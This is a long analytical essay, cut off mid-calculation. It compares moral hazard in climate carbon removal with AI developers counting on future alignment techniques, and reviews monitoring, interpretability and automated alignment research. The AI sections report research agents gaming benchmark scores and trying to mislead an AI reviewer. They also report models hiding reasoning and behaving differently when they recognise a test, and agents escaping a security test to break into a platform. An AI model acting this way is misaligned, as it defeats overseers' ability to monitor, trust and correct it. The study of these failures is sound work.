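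Two further experiments in 2019 included carbon removal, and their results were less consistent. Among liberal-leaning users, 2.06 per cent signed up for the newsletter after seeing an advertisement about cutting emissions. The rate was 1.32 per cent when the advertisement described removal and warned readers not to let it distract them from cuts, and 1.17 per cent when it presented removal as a way to avoid cuts. Sign-ups among moderates fell by more than half with either removal advertisement, while the smaller fall among conservatives was not statistically significant. The experiment that counted likes found small rises and falls.

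Merk and Wagner conclude that there is little support for moral hazard or for its opposite. The newsletter figures seem to show more than a small effect, but its cause is unclear. The version that promoted removal asked people to support the group's work on removal, so a poor response may only mean that the subject didn't interest them. The version with the warning asked people to support emission cuts, so its results are better evidence of deterrence. But it was also longer than the plain advertisement and mentioned an unfamiliar technology in its first line, and either could have put readers off.

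Smaller experiments on removal have also produced mixed results, according to Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (2024). They cite a 2017 paper by Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, who argued that learning about removal can make climate change seem less threatening, and a 2022 study by Hart and colleagues that found no moral hazard.

Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's own experiment was on solar geoengineering. They preregistered their hypotheses and recruited American participants, 2,284 of whom passed attention and comprehension checks. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to cut emissions, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to keep them from guessing the study's purpose. Participants could then give money they had earned in the experiment to a charity.

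Of those who had read about solar geoengineering, 15.4 per cent gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.3 and 14.8 per cent in the other groups. Clicks on a climate petition and support for a carbon tax were slightly lower, but chance could easily explain the differences. The study is large enough to rule out a dramatic effect, but within its margin of error, reading about solar geoengineering could still have reduced the share who gave by almost 3 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

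A survey experiment with 2,509 US residents in April 2024, published in 2025, produced a similar result. Participants read a balanced account of solar geoengineering, a message about cutting emissions, both, or neither. Average support for eight climate policies hardly differed between the groups. The account of solar geoengineering made people less confident that technology could solve the problem without large emission cuts, and more worried that the world might have to resort to dangerous technologies. A description that includes the risks may act as a warning, which would offset any temptation to relax about emissions.

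Less balanced descriptions do seem to weaken support for emission cuts. Raimi and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans became less supportive of cuts after reading a very optimistic account of solar geoengineering. Some people may also be more susceptible than others. In *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, Corner and Pidgeon (2014) asked 610 people in the UK about carbon removal and solar geoengineering together. Those who doubted climate change, or who put a high value on their own success, were more likely to agree that the prospect of geoengineering made them less inclined to change their behaviour. But people were only predicting their own behaviour, and many of the doubters may not have been planning to change anything.

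A recent game suggests why optimistic descriptions of solar geoengineering matter. In *Climate Intervention and Mitigation*, Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026) had groups of players decide how much to contribute to emission cuts that benefited everyone, and varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally made larger cuts when the technology was available than when it wasn't, but the cuts shrank significantly as it became more effective and more certain. Players with the most to gain from it made smaller cuts, while those it could hurt made larger ones to limit its role.

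Nearly all the surveys describe an untested, risky technology. If Cherry and colleagues are right, the surveys' reassuring results may not last once the technology starts to work. The finding may apply more strongly to carbon removal, which has fewer obvious victims and so gives fewer people a reason to cut emissions more in response. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same game with removal.

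### Why models and plans show more deterrence than people do

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different decisions. An experiment measures whether a paragraph of text changes what members of the public want, whereas a ministry deciding when to close coal plants considers costs, targets and industry demands. It can postpone the closures because a model projects that removal will be cheaper, even if voters remain as worried about climate change as before.

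Researchers who define moral hazard narrowly, as a change in individual attitudes, tend to conclude that the concern is overstated. Those who study institutions are more worried, because companies that profit from fossil fuels have a strong incentive to promote a distant alternative to emission cuts, whether or not the public believes in it.

The evidence on each side has a weakness. Facebook likes are poor evidence of how energy ministries behave. A model designed to minimise costs will always replace expensive cuts with cheap removal, so that result isn't evidence about politics. To show that removal has delayed real cuts, someone would have to know what governments would have done if nobody had proposed it. The philosopher Benjamin Hale, whose argument Corner and Pidgeon summarise, thinks this defeats the moral hazard objection, because no one can test a claim about climate policies that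 never existed.

Hale overstates the point. Researchers can't rerun history, but they can compare countries that expect a lot of carbon removal with similar countries that expect little, or track how a government responds when its removal forecast collapses, as Finland's did. Until they do, it is reasonable to suspect that expected removal weakens emission cuts in real policy, but the evidence is incomplete.

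### Whether discouraging removal is the greater danger

Supporters of carbon removal argue that holding the technology back for fear that it will weaken emission cuts makes it more likely to fail when the world needs it. Carbon Gap, a group that campaigns for removal, says that deployment must begin immediately to reach the scale needed by midcentury, and that an early start also lowers the risk of failure.

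Fear of moral hazard influenced early research on carbon removal, according to *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026). Critics long treated removal as an admission of defeat and a source of political cover for polluters. Adaptation to climate change, such as building sea walls, once met the same complaint and is now an ordinary part of policy. In the game described in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), ordinary players showed no moral hazard, but the players who acted as policymakers expected it of them to some extent. A policymaker who wrongly expects moral hazard may reject a useful technology.

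The National Academies committee also wanted research to start soon, but did not see that as a reason to postpone cuts. In *Scaling carbon removal without delaying emission reductions*, Ampah, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that removal can either prolong fossil fuel use or bring net zero closer, depending on how governments design their policies. One common proposal is to set separate targets for cuts and for removal.

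Many companies and officials respond to the dispute by saying the world needs to "do both". Markusson and colleagues think this slogan is nearly empty, because it fits a plan of nine tenths cuts and a plan of nine tenths removal equally well. They sort public statements by how much each commits the speaker to. One of the vaguest comes from a carbon removal marketplace, which compares the atmosphere to a bath and says we should both turn off the tap and pull out the plug. The insurer Axa commits to more by putting emission cuts "first and foremost", but doesn't say how large they should be. The Club of Rome, a think tank, meets their standard by saying that by 2050 the world must stop burning coal without carbon capture and reduce its use of oil and gas by 60 to 90 per cent.

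Markusson and colleagues want anyone who promotes carbon removal to state how much it can contribute compared with emission cuts, and which emissions it is for. They support this with examples but have not tested whether vague wording delays cuts. Merk and Wagner compared advertisements presenting removal as an addition to cuts with advertisements presenting it as a replacement, and found no consistent difference in how people responded. Precise wording is probably more useful for holding governments and companies to account, since critics can compare a stated amount of removal with the amount actually removed. Markusson and colleagues accept that better wording will not be enough without regulation and public planning.

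## How AI developers use future safety techniques as a reason to continue

AI developers who rely on future safety techniques rarely quantify what they expect those techniques to do. They make their case in essays and announcements, so anyone who wants to test the reasoning has to first assemble it from several documents.

### The argument in steps

1. More capable AI systems bring new dangers.
2. The techniques that would contain these dangers do not yet exist.
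3. More capable systems will help people find those techniques.
4. Therefore developers should continue to build more capable systems.

Premise 1 is largely fact. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) got out of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who heads OpenAI's rival Anthropic, worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

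Premise 2 is also true, and the companies acknowledge it. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it does not know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, says he believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He does not say that scaling at full speed is already irresponsible, or give a date when it will be.

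Premise 3 is a forecast. AI agents have done well on some narrow alignment problems, but AI systems may not help with research enough, or soon enough.

The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. Someone who accepts all three could still say that developers should stop at the systems they have and use them to work on safety. The conclusion also requires that the techniques arrive before the dangers become unmanageable, and that whatever goes wrong in the meantime does less harm than waiting would. Because a company can train a system without deploying it, the case for deploying now further depends on deployment providing something that training alone can't.

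Developers give three reasons for thinking stronger systems would make people safer. They expect AI to do much of the alignment research, they want strong AI to defend against other AI, and they say researchers can't learn about the dangers of systems nobody has built. These uses differ in how widely a system must be released. An AI that does alignment research can stay inside the company, a defensive tool has to reach the people it protects, and a system built for study may never need to leave the laboratory.

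### Superalignment

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI announced a plan to have AI do alignment research. The company said it had no way to control an AI system much smarter than people. Its main alignment technique relied on people judging a system's answers, and people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. OpenAI therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, scale up its work with a great deal of computing power, and align much smarter systems step by step.

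The plan needed a first automated researcher that people could trust. OpenAI proposed to:

- train it with the help of other AI systems, which would assist people in judging difficult answers;
- search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings;
- train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether these methods caught them.

OpenAI aimed to solve the core technical problems within four years, by July 2027. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured. It would consider the problems solved if its evidence and arguments convinced researchers in machine learning and AI safety. If the effort fell short, OpenAI hoped that the findings would at least help people plan.

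OpenAI's plan had a date, a budget and a standard of proof, which made it more specific than most national plans for carbon removal. But the techniques it promised did not yet exist, and neither did air capture at $100 a tonne. OpenAI pointed to promising early experiments and better ways of measuring progress, but it also wrote that it needed breakthroughs.

The budget was also smaller than it sounds, because a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 was a fixed amount. If the company's total had then grown tenfold, the team's share would have fallen to 2 per cent.

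Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team didn't get even that. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that its computing budget never came close to the promised level and that OpenAI's leaders routinely turned down its requests for more. One said that nobody had explained how to count the 20 per cent, which could have meant an even share each year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first and nearly everything in the fourth year.

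In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, which disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not answer his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to rise to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models then in development over devising theoretical methods for later ones.

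OpenAI's Superalignment project is poor evidence about whether AI can do alignment research, because nobody tried it at the promised scale. It is better evidence of the risk of relying on a future safety fix that the same company has to fund. OpenAI kept building stronger models after it stopped funding the team meant to make them safe, though other staff continued to work on safety. Climate plans that postpone emissions cuts have the same weakness, because nobody has to set aside money to remove the carbon dioxide later.

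### AI that does the alignment research

OpenAI kept pursuing the idea after the team ended. It now aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would work under human supervision on both alignment and deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. The 2023 plan was to use an automated researcher to solve alignment by mid-2027, eight months before OpenAI now aims to have the researcher.

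OpenAI's earlier plan was for an automated alignment researcher, but the new automated researcher can make systems more capable as well as safer. How much it helps safety therefore depends largely on how OpenAI divides its time between the two. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agents' effort for every workday of human labour, but it did not publish the share of that effort that went to alignment.

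Suppose that at the present pace a dangerous system is D years away and the technique for controlling it is A years away. If AI makes capabilities research k times faster and alignment research m times faster, the technique arrives first only if

A / m < D / k, or equivalently m / k > A / D

If a dangerous system is 4 years away and the safety technique for it is 6 years away, alignment research has to speed up at least one and a half times as much as capabilities research for the technique to arrive in time. Speeding up both equally makes the technique arrive sooner, but still after the dangerous system. If both go three times faster, for example, the technique arrives in 2 years and the system in 16 months.

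OpenAI says it "cannot assume" that alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities. It also says that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It sees possible help with alignment as a reason to develop automated research, but not as a reason to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the aim is to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control. He adds that if the company can't meet certain safety standards without slowing down, the standards should come first.

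Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is "least certain about" how alignment would be solved under full recursive self-improvement. AI systems might find solutions that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop if they can't find any. Or the occasional misbehaviour of today's systems might grow worse as these systems build their successors, until people lose control. Anthropic also thinks that people may be unable to build the tools they need to tell which of these is happening. That would be a serious problem for anyone relying on a later fix, because they need to know whether it has worked.

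The calculation above treats A as fixed, which may be too optimistic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a rapid acceleration to make alignment technically harder and the consequences of failure worse. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, though he describes these figures as rough subjective beliefs. He also thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

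### Defence against other AI

Pachocki thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He expects that agents will be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems, and that some will pursue their own aims and get people to cooperate through bargaining, trickery or blackmail. Defenders would need strong AI to secure infrastructure, invent new kinds of protection and stop rogue agents as they act. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) likewise expects AI to be among the best defences against AI that other people build carelessly or use maliciously.

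Good evidence from computer security supports this reason. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software during the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to secure such software. The main difficulty then became fixing the flaws fast enough. A stronger model might help write the repairs, but finding more flaws would not reduce the backlog.

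Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's argument circular because the proposed solution to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. This criticism is less fair if others will build dangerous systems whatever OpenAI does, because OpenAI can then add protection without adding much danger. But OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, and if the leading companies' systems are the most dangerous, each new defensive model is also something to defend against.

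A defensive system also has to be aligned, as Pachocki acknowledges. It would need wide access to the networks it guards, so a misaligned one could do a great deal of damage. Defence can't substitute for the missing alignment techniques, because it depends on them.

Lehane borrows Brockman's phrase "defenders window" for the limited time in which defenders can use frontier AI before attackers have anything as strong. He expects models from around the world, including ones anybody can download, to approach today's frontier. That is an excellent reason to get the best existing models to defenders quickly, but a weaker reason to train the next one, which other developers will presumably also match in time.

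### Systems for researchers to study

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

The history of alignment techniques supports this argument to some extent. Pachocki observes that progress on alignment and monitoring has usually been linked to general progress in AI. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, or inspecting the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI could develop this only once it had models that reasoned in writing. But Pachocki also reports that the method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can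 do more without writing it down.

The need for models to study is never, by itself, a reason to stop, since researchers will always be able to learn something new from the next model. Amodei instead argues that because current models are a "gold mine", now is the time to slow down and learn from them. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

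His account of 2023 is open to doubt. In July of that year, OpenAI wrote that it could use existing models to study many of the problems of aligning much smarter systems. Both views may be partly right, since researchers could already test how a weak model might supervise a stronger one, but could learn little about agents that work for days. The disagreement shows how hard it is to predict when a model will be advanced enough to study.

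Pachocki is less hopeful about what people can learn from today's models. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of generalisation (how a system will behave in situations unlike its training), and he thinks they are unlikely to get one soon without help from more powerful AI. If he is right, a slowdown would give them time to test their methods thoroughly, but perhaps not to understand why the methods work.

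### Training, internal use and public release

Each reason supports some uses of a new system better than others.

| Reason for continuing | Training | Internal use | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do the alignment research | Yes, up to the level the research needs | Yes, for safety research | No |
| Defence needs strong AI | Yes, if existing models are too weak | Yes, for the company's own security | To defenders first |
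| Researchers need systems to study | Yes, in small steps | Some, under close watch | Only for what private tests can't reveal |

An expected fix can justify further training only under certain conditions, because a system can do harm before anyone deploys it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for each stage: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and says that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a system for good results.

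Internal use is harder to limit than it appears from the table. An agent that can run alignment experiments can usually run capabilities experiments too, and a company under commercial pressure will want it to do both, even though the first reason justifies only the alignment work.

Public release has the least support. The best argument for it is defence, since small firms and hospitals need protection as much as large software companies do. But public release gives attackers the system too, unless its safeguards can distinguish them from defenders. Wide use will also expose some failures that no laboratory test would find, but a company can learn about many of these from a small group of customers.

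A developer could reply that sales pay for safety research. That might be true, but the case then depends on how much of the revenue goes to safety, and Superalignment is a reason to ask for that figure. Developers also have other reasons to release their systems, above all AI's potential benefits in medicine and science. Those benefits count in favour of deployment whether or not anyone expects a better alignment technique, so they aren't evidence that one will arrive in time.

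### Does anyone defend the crude version?

None of these companies publicly defends the crude version of the argument, that developers can go as fast as they like because a fix will come. Pachocki calls the idea of racing forward at all costs absurd, and warns against using the need for defence as "an excuse for recklessness". He wants developers to direct automated research towards alignment and to coordinate on slowing down as needed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Sutskever, who once led Superalignment, was among them.

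Critics reply that developers' conduct matters more than their essays. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, accuses Anthropic in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage, and of abandoning promises to pause unsafe development. The charge of secrecy is weak, because Anthropic has published a long account of how much of its own work AI now does. But a company can reject in writing the crude argument that an expected fix justifies deployment now, and still act much as that argument recommends.

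The best argument for continuing depends only partly on a later fix. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Anthropic adds that one company pausing alone would mainly change who was in the lead. The company expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. On this view, a careful developer can spread good safety practices and help defenders by staying near the front, and dropping out would not remove the danger.

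Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people can't build AI safely. Expecting a future fix can support the belief that they can, and so become a reason to continue. Outsiders can't easily check what a company believes, although his proposal to have independent evaluators work inside every frontier company would help. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and assesses a firmer rule that he also supports, under which a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait.

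Eli Lifland, who works on AI forecasts at the AI Futures Project, welcomes the rule but doubts it provides enough time. In his group's model, the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks, though both estimates are very uncertain. Lifland calls the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous". Even with that help, he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

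## What alignment techniques can do now and how fast they improve

The National Academies committee could compare how many tonnes of carbon dioxide the world could remove with how many it would need to remove. Alignment has no agreed unit, and nobody has worked out how much of it would be enough, so any estimate of what alignment techniques can do now has to combine narrower measurements.

### What would count as capacity

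How much alignment is enough depends on what the system does. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 100,000 is harmful. That is 10 harmful actions a day. If staff review every action before it takes effect, the company may be able to accept that rate. If the agents act alone and the company can accept only one harmful action a year, the rate has to fall by a factor of 3,650. If the company runs ten times as many agents, the rate has to fall by another factor of ten. So the need, N in the capacity test, grows as developers make systems more capable and use them more widely.

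An average rate also misses the case that worries many alignment researchers most, in which a system behaves well on every test and then does something disastrous when it gets the chance.

Researchers therefore measure things that are easier to observe and use them as proxies.

| Measure | What researchers record | What they want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Performance gap recovered | How much a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels | Whether people could supervise AI smarter than themselves |
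| Safety gap closed | Better scores on tests for a known failure, such as deception | Whether the system will behave well in real use |
| Monitorability | How well a monitor separates bad behaviour from good in tests | Whether it would catch a system that was hiding something |
| Task success | The share of research tasks that agents finish unaided | How soon AI could build its own successors |

### A weak teacher and a strong student

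*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) studied a small version of the problem behind Superalignment, with a weak model in place of human supervisors. The weak model labels some examples, many of them incorrectly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model may copy the mistakes, or it may learn the intended task and outperform the weak model.

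Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, and S is the strong student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels. C, the ceiling, is the same student's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that reaches 75 per cent has a PGR of 0.75. With a PGR of 1, that student would reach the 80 per cent ceiling and still be wrong one time in five.

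The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had 4 billion, both tiny by current standards. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum, and reached 0.97 within five days. In the example above, these scores correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 per cent accuracy. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

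The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They worked for a combined 800 hours, while the two people were tuning known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly tuning their methods to the test. The researchers had given each agent a different starting point, such as reweighting the training data. Without these, the agents all moved towards similar ideas and scored a little under three times as high as the people.

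The methods worked less well on new data than on the data the agents had used to find them. The best one scored 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task, which was still double the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

Wen and colleagues then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes this as a trial of the agents' most effective method. But the full report gives the tested method a PGR of 0.78, lower than the best method's, so the best one has apparently not had a production trial.

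The failed method estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong by comparing the teacher's labels with the strong model's untrained preferences. On Anthropic's production data, these preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences poorly, because they asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B. They may be right, but until somebody repeats the trial, this study provides no evidence that the agents' discoveries help a commercial model.

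The agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On the coding task, one ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also worked out the correct labels by changing single predictions and checking whether the score rose. The researchers detected and disqualified these attempts.

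Anthropic acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because a single number measures success, and that most alignment problems are much less clear-cut. OpenAI's abandoned Superalignment plan needed automated researchers that people could trust on those problems too.

### Ten known failures

In August 2026 Anthropic moved from studying a stand-in for alignment to studying actual alignment failures in models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covers ten of these failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each attempt got about half an hour of training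 on one chip.

On each benchmark, the measure is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the retraining covers:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75 per cent of the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined them with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives 43 per cent, where an ordinary average would give 63. If a method makes no progress on one benchmark, its combined score is zero.

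The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved scores on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods mostly still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and in tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents new situations to provoke bad behaviour.

These results are much better than April's because they concern real faults and survived several independent checks. The agents' advantage over people is less impressive. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, against an average of 20 per cent for six experienced safety researchers. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. The researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents'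 score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

A backstop's capacity also depends on its side effects. Anthropic's summary says the fixes did not degrade the models' capabilities, but an appendix to the full report shows that the models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases. In five of them, the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods still passed because the check compared margins of error, and with so few test questions it could detect only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

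#### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

A smaller experiment was the most relevant to the argument about future fixes. Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on it. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8.

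If this result is typical, a cheap automated process can already do most of what a leading developer's alignment training does, at least as Petri measures it. However, Petri was an independent check in the main experiments, while here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score directly, and the 65 per cent is the best of more than 50 tries. Opus 4.8 is also only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 on the index that Chen and colleagues used (158 against 156), so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much smarter system. And the released model, with all of Anthropic's alignment training, still left 28 per cent of the measured gap.

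#### Cheating and other limits

A monitor checked the transcripts of about 1,600 attempts from the main experiments and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, the agent reran a method hoping to get a better score by chance. In 10 it wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating.

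The monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8, and it relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning, where they tended to state what they were doing. One described its reruns as "just a lottery". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating but warns that this may not hold for future models.

Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers make models into capable agents. Their method also requires a benchmark for each failure, so it can't fix one that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to test. Developers could reasonably say these techniques work on known, measurable faults, but the argument for continuing to scale also depends on being able to fix unknown ones.

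### Reading what a model writes

OpenAI's main way of monitoring a model has been to read its chain of thought. Pachocki explains that this worked because OpenAI rewards a model for the outcome of its reasoning and does not train the reasoning itself, so the model has no direct incentive to leave a bad plan out of its chain of thought. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable.

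In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to deceive a monitor. Six months later, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning was "progressively diminishing". Besides the two causes already described (better control over reasoning and more reasoning without writing), he points to how people now use agents, whose reasoning is mixed with messages to people, other agents and software tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so what it trains is no longer clearly separate from the reasoning it leaves alone.

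OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) traces the decline in monitorability to particular stages of training. During pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The researchers found that models that predict better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them, but they note that both abilities are imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning might not do so.

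Monitoring at least has a metric. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI paper, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it lets pass, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 90 per cent of bad actions and flags 5 per cent of good ones scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The score does not account for how rare bad behaviour is. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. The monitor in the example would catch 90 of them, miss 10 and raise about 50,000 false alarms. Whether that is good enough depends on who checks the alarms and how much damage the missed 10 can do.

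Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra, part of OpenAI's newest family of models, is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to OpenAI's own safety documentation, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI has used written reasoning to study how its models behave in unfamiliar situations, so claims about better alignment become harder to check as the reasoning becomes less informative.

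The post argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan and that reading the chain of thought will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. Pachocki is more hopeful and thinks researchers may find ways to restore the method, or combine it with monitors that directly access a model's internal activity.

Some early evidence supports him. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries information about its eventual answer. They and their colleagues tried it on three models whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, for instance by training them against a monitor. It helped with all three. Nobody has yet shown that it would work on a system like Astra. It also means training the reasoning, which OpenAI has tried to avoid, although the reward involves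 no monitor that the model could learn to fool.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers inspect the numbers inside a model instead of reading what it writes. The field's most ambitious aim was to break a neural network down into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. A developer who could do that would not have to rely on the model's own statements.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced in December that Anthropic's team had moved away from this aim and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while tools that translate its internal activity into ordinary text have made better progress. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be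 a primary line of defence.

The change is partly due to the decline of the older method, reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team expects to need tools for examining models' internals sooner than it had planned. It also needs them to investigate past incidents, including attacks by models on real computer systems.

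Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in one set of tests but had often recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered its internal activity to weaken that recognition, it misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The original score of zero was accurate only for how the model acts when it thinks it is being tested.

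The newer tools can find this kind of awareness even when a model doesn't mention it. One of these tools, which turns a model's internal activity into readable descriptions, did so when Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, according to *AI safety at the frontier*, a round-up of recent papers.

The change of direction at both companies can support either side of the argument about relying on future techniques. It is safer to predict that some technique will help than that a particular one will. Interpretability is more useful to developers now than it was two years ago, but anyone who had justified scaling by expecting researchers to fully explain neural networks would have been relying on a project that two of the leading teams have since put aside.

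### Safeguards that fail together

Developers reply that no single technique has to be perfect because they use several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. If alignment training fails, monitoring may catch the problem, and if monitoring fails, limits on what the system can access may contain it.

Suppose there are two safeguards, and each fails in 10 per cent of dangerous situations. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both fail in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have a common cause, such as a model that recognises tests and conceals its intentions. This cause is present in 5 per cent of situations and defeats both safeguards. In the other 95 per cent, they still fail separately, and occasionally coincide. The chance that both fail is

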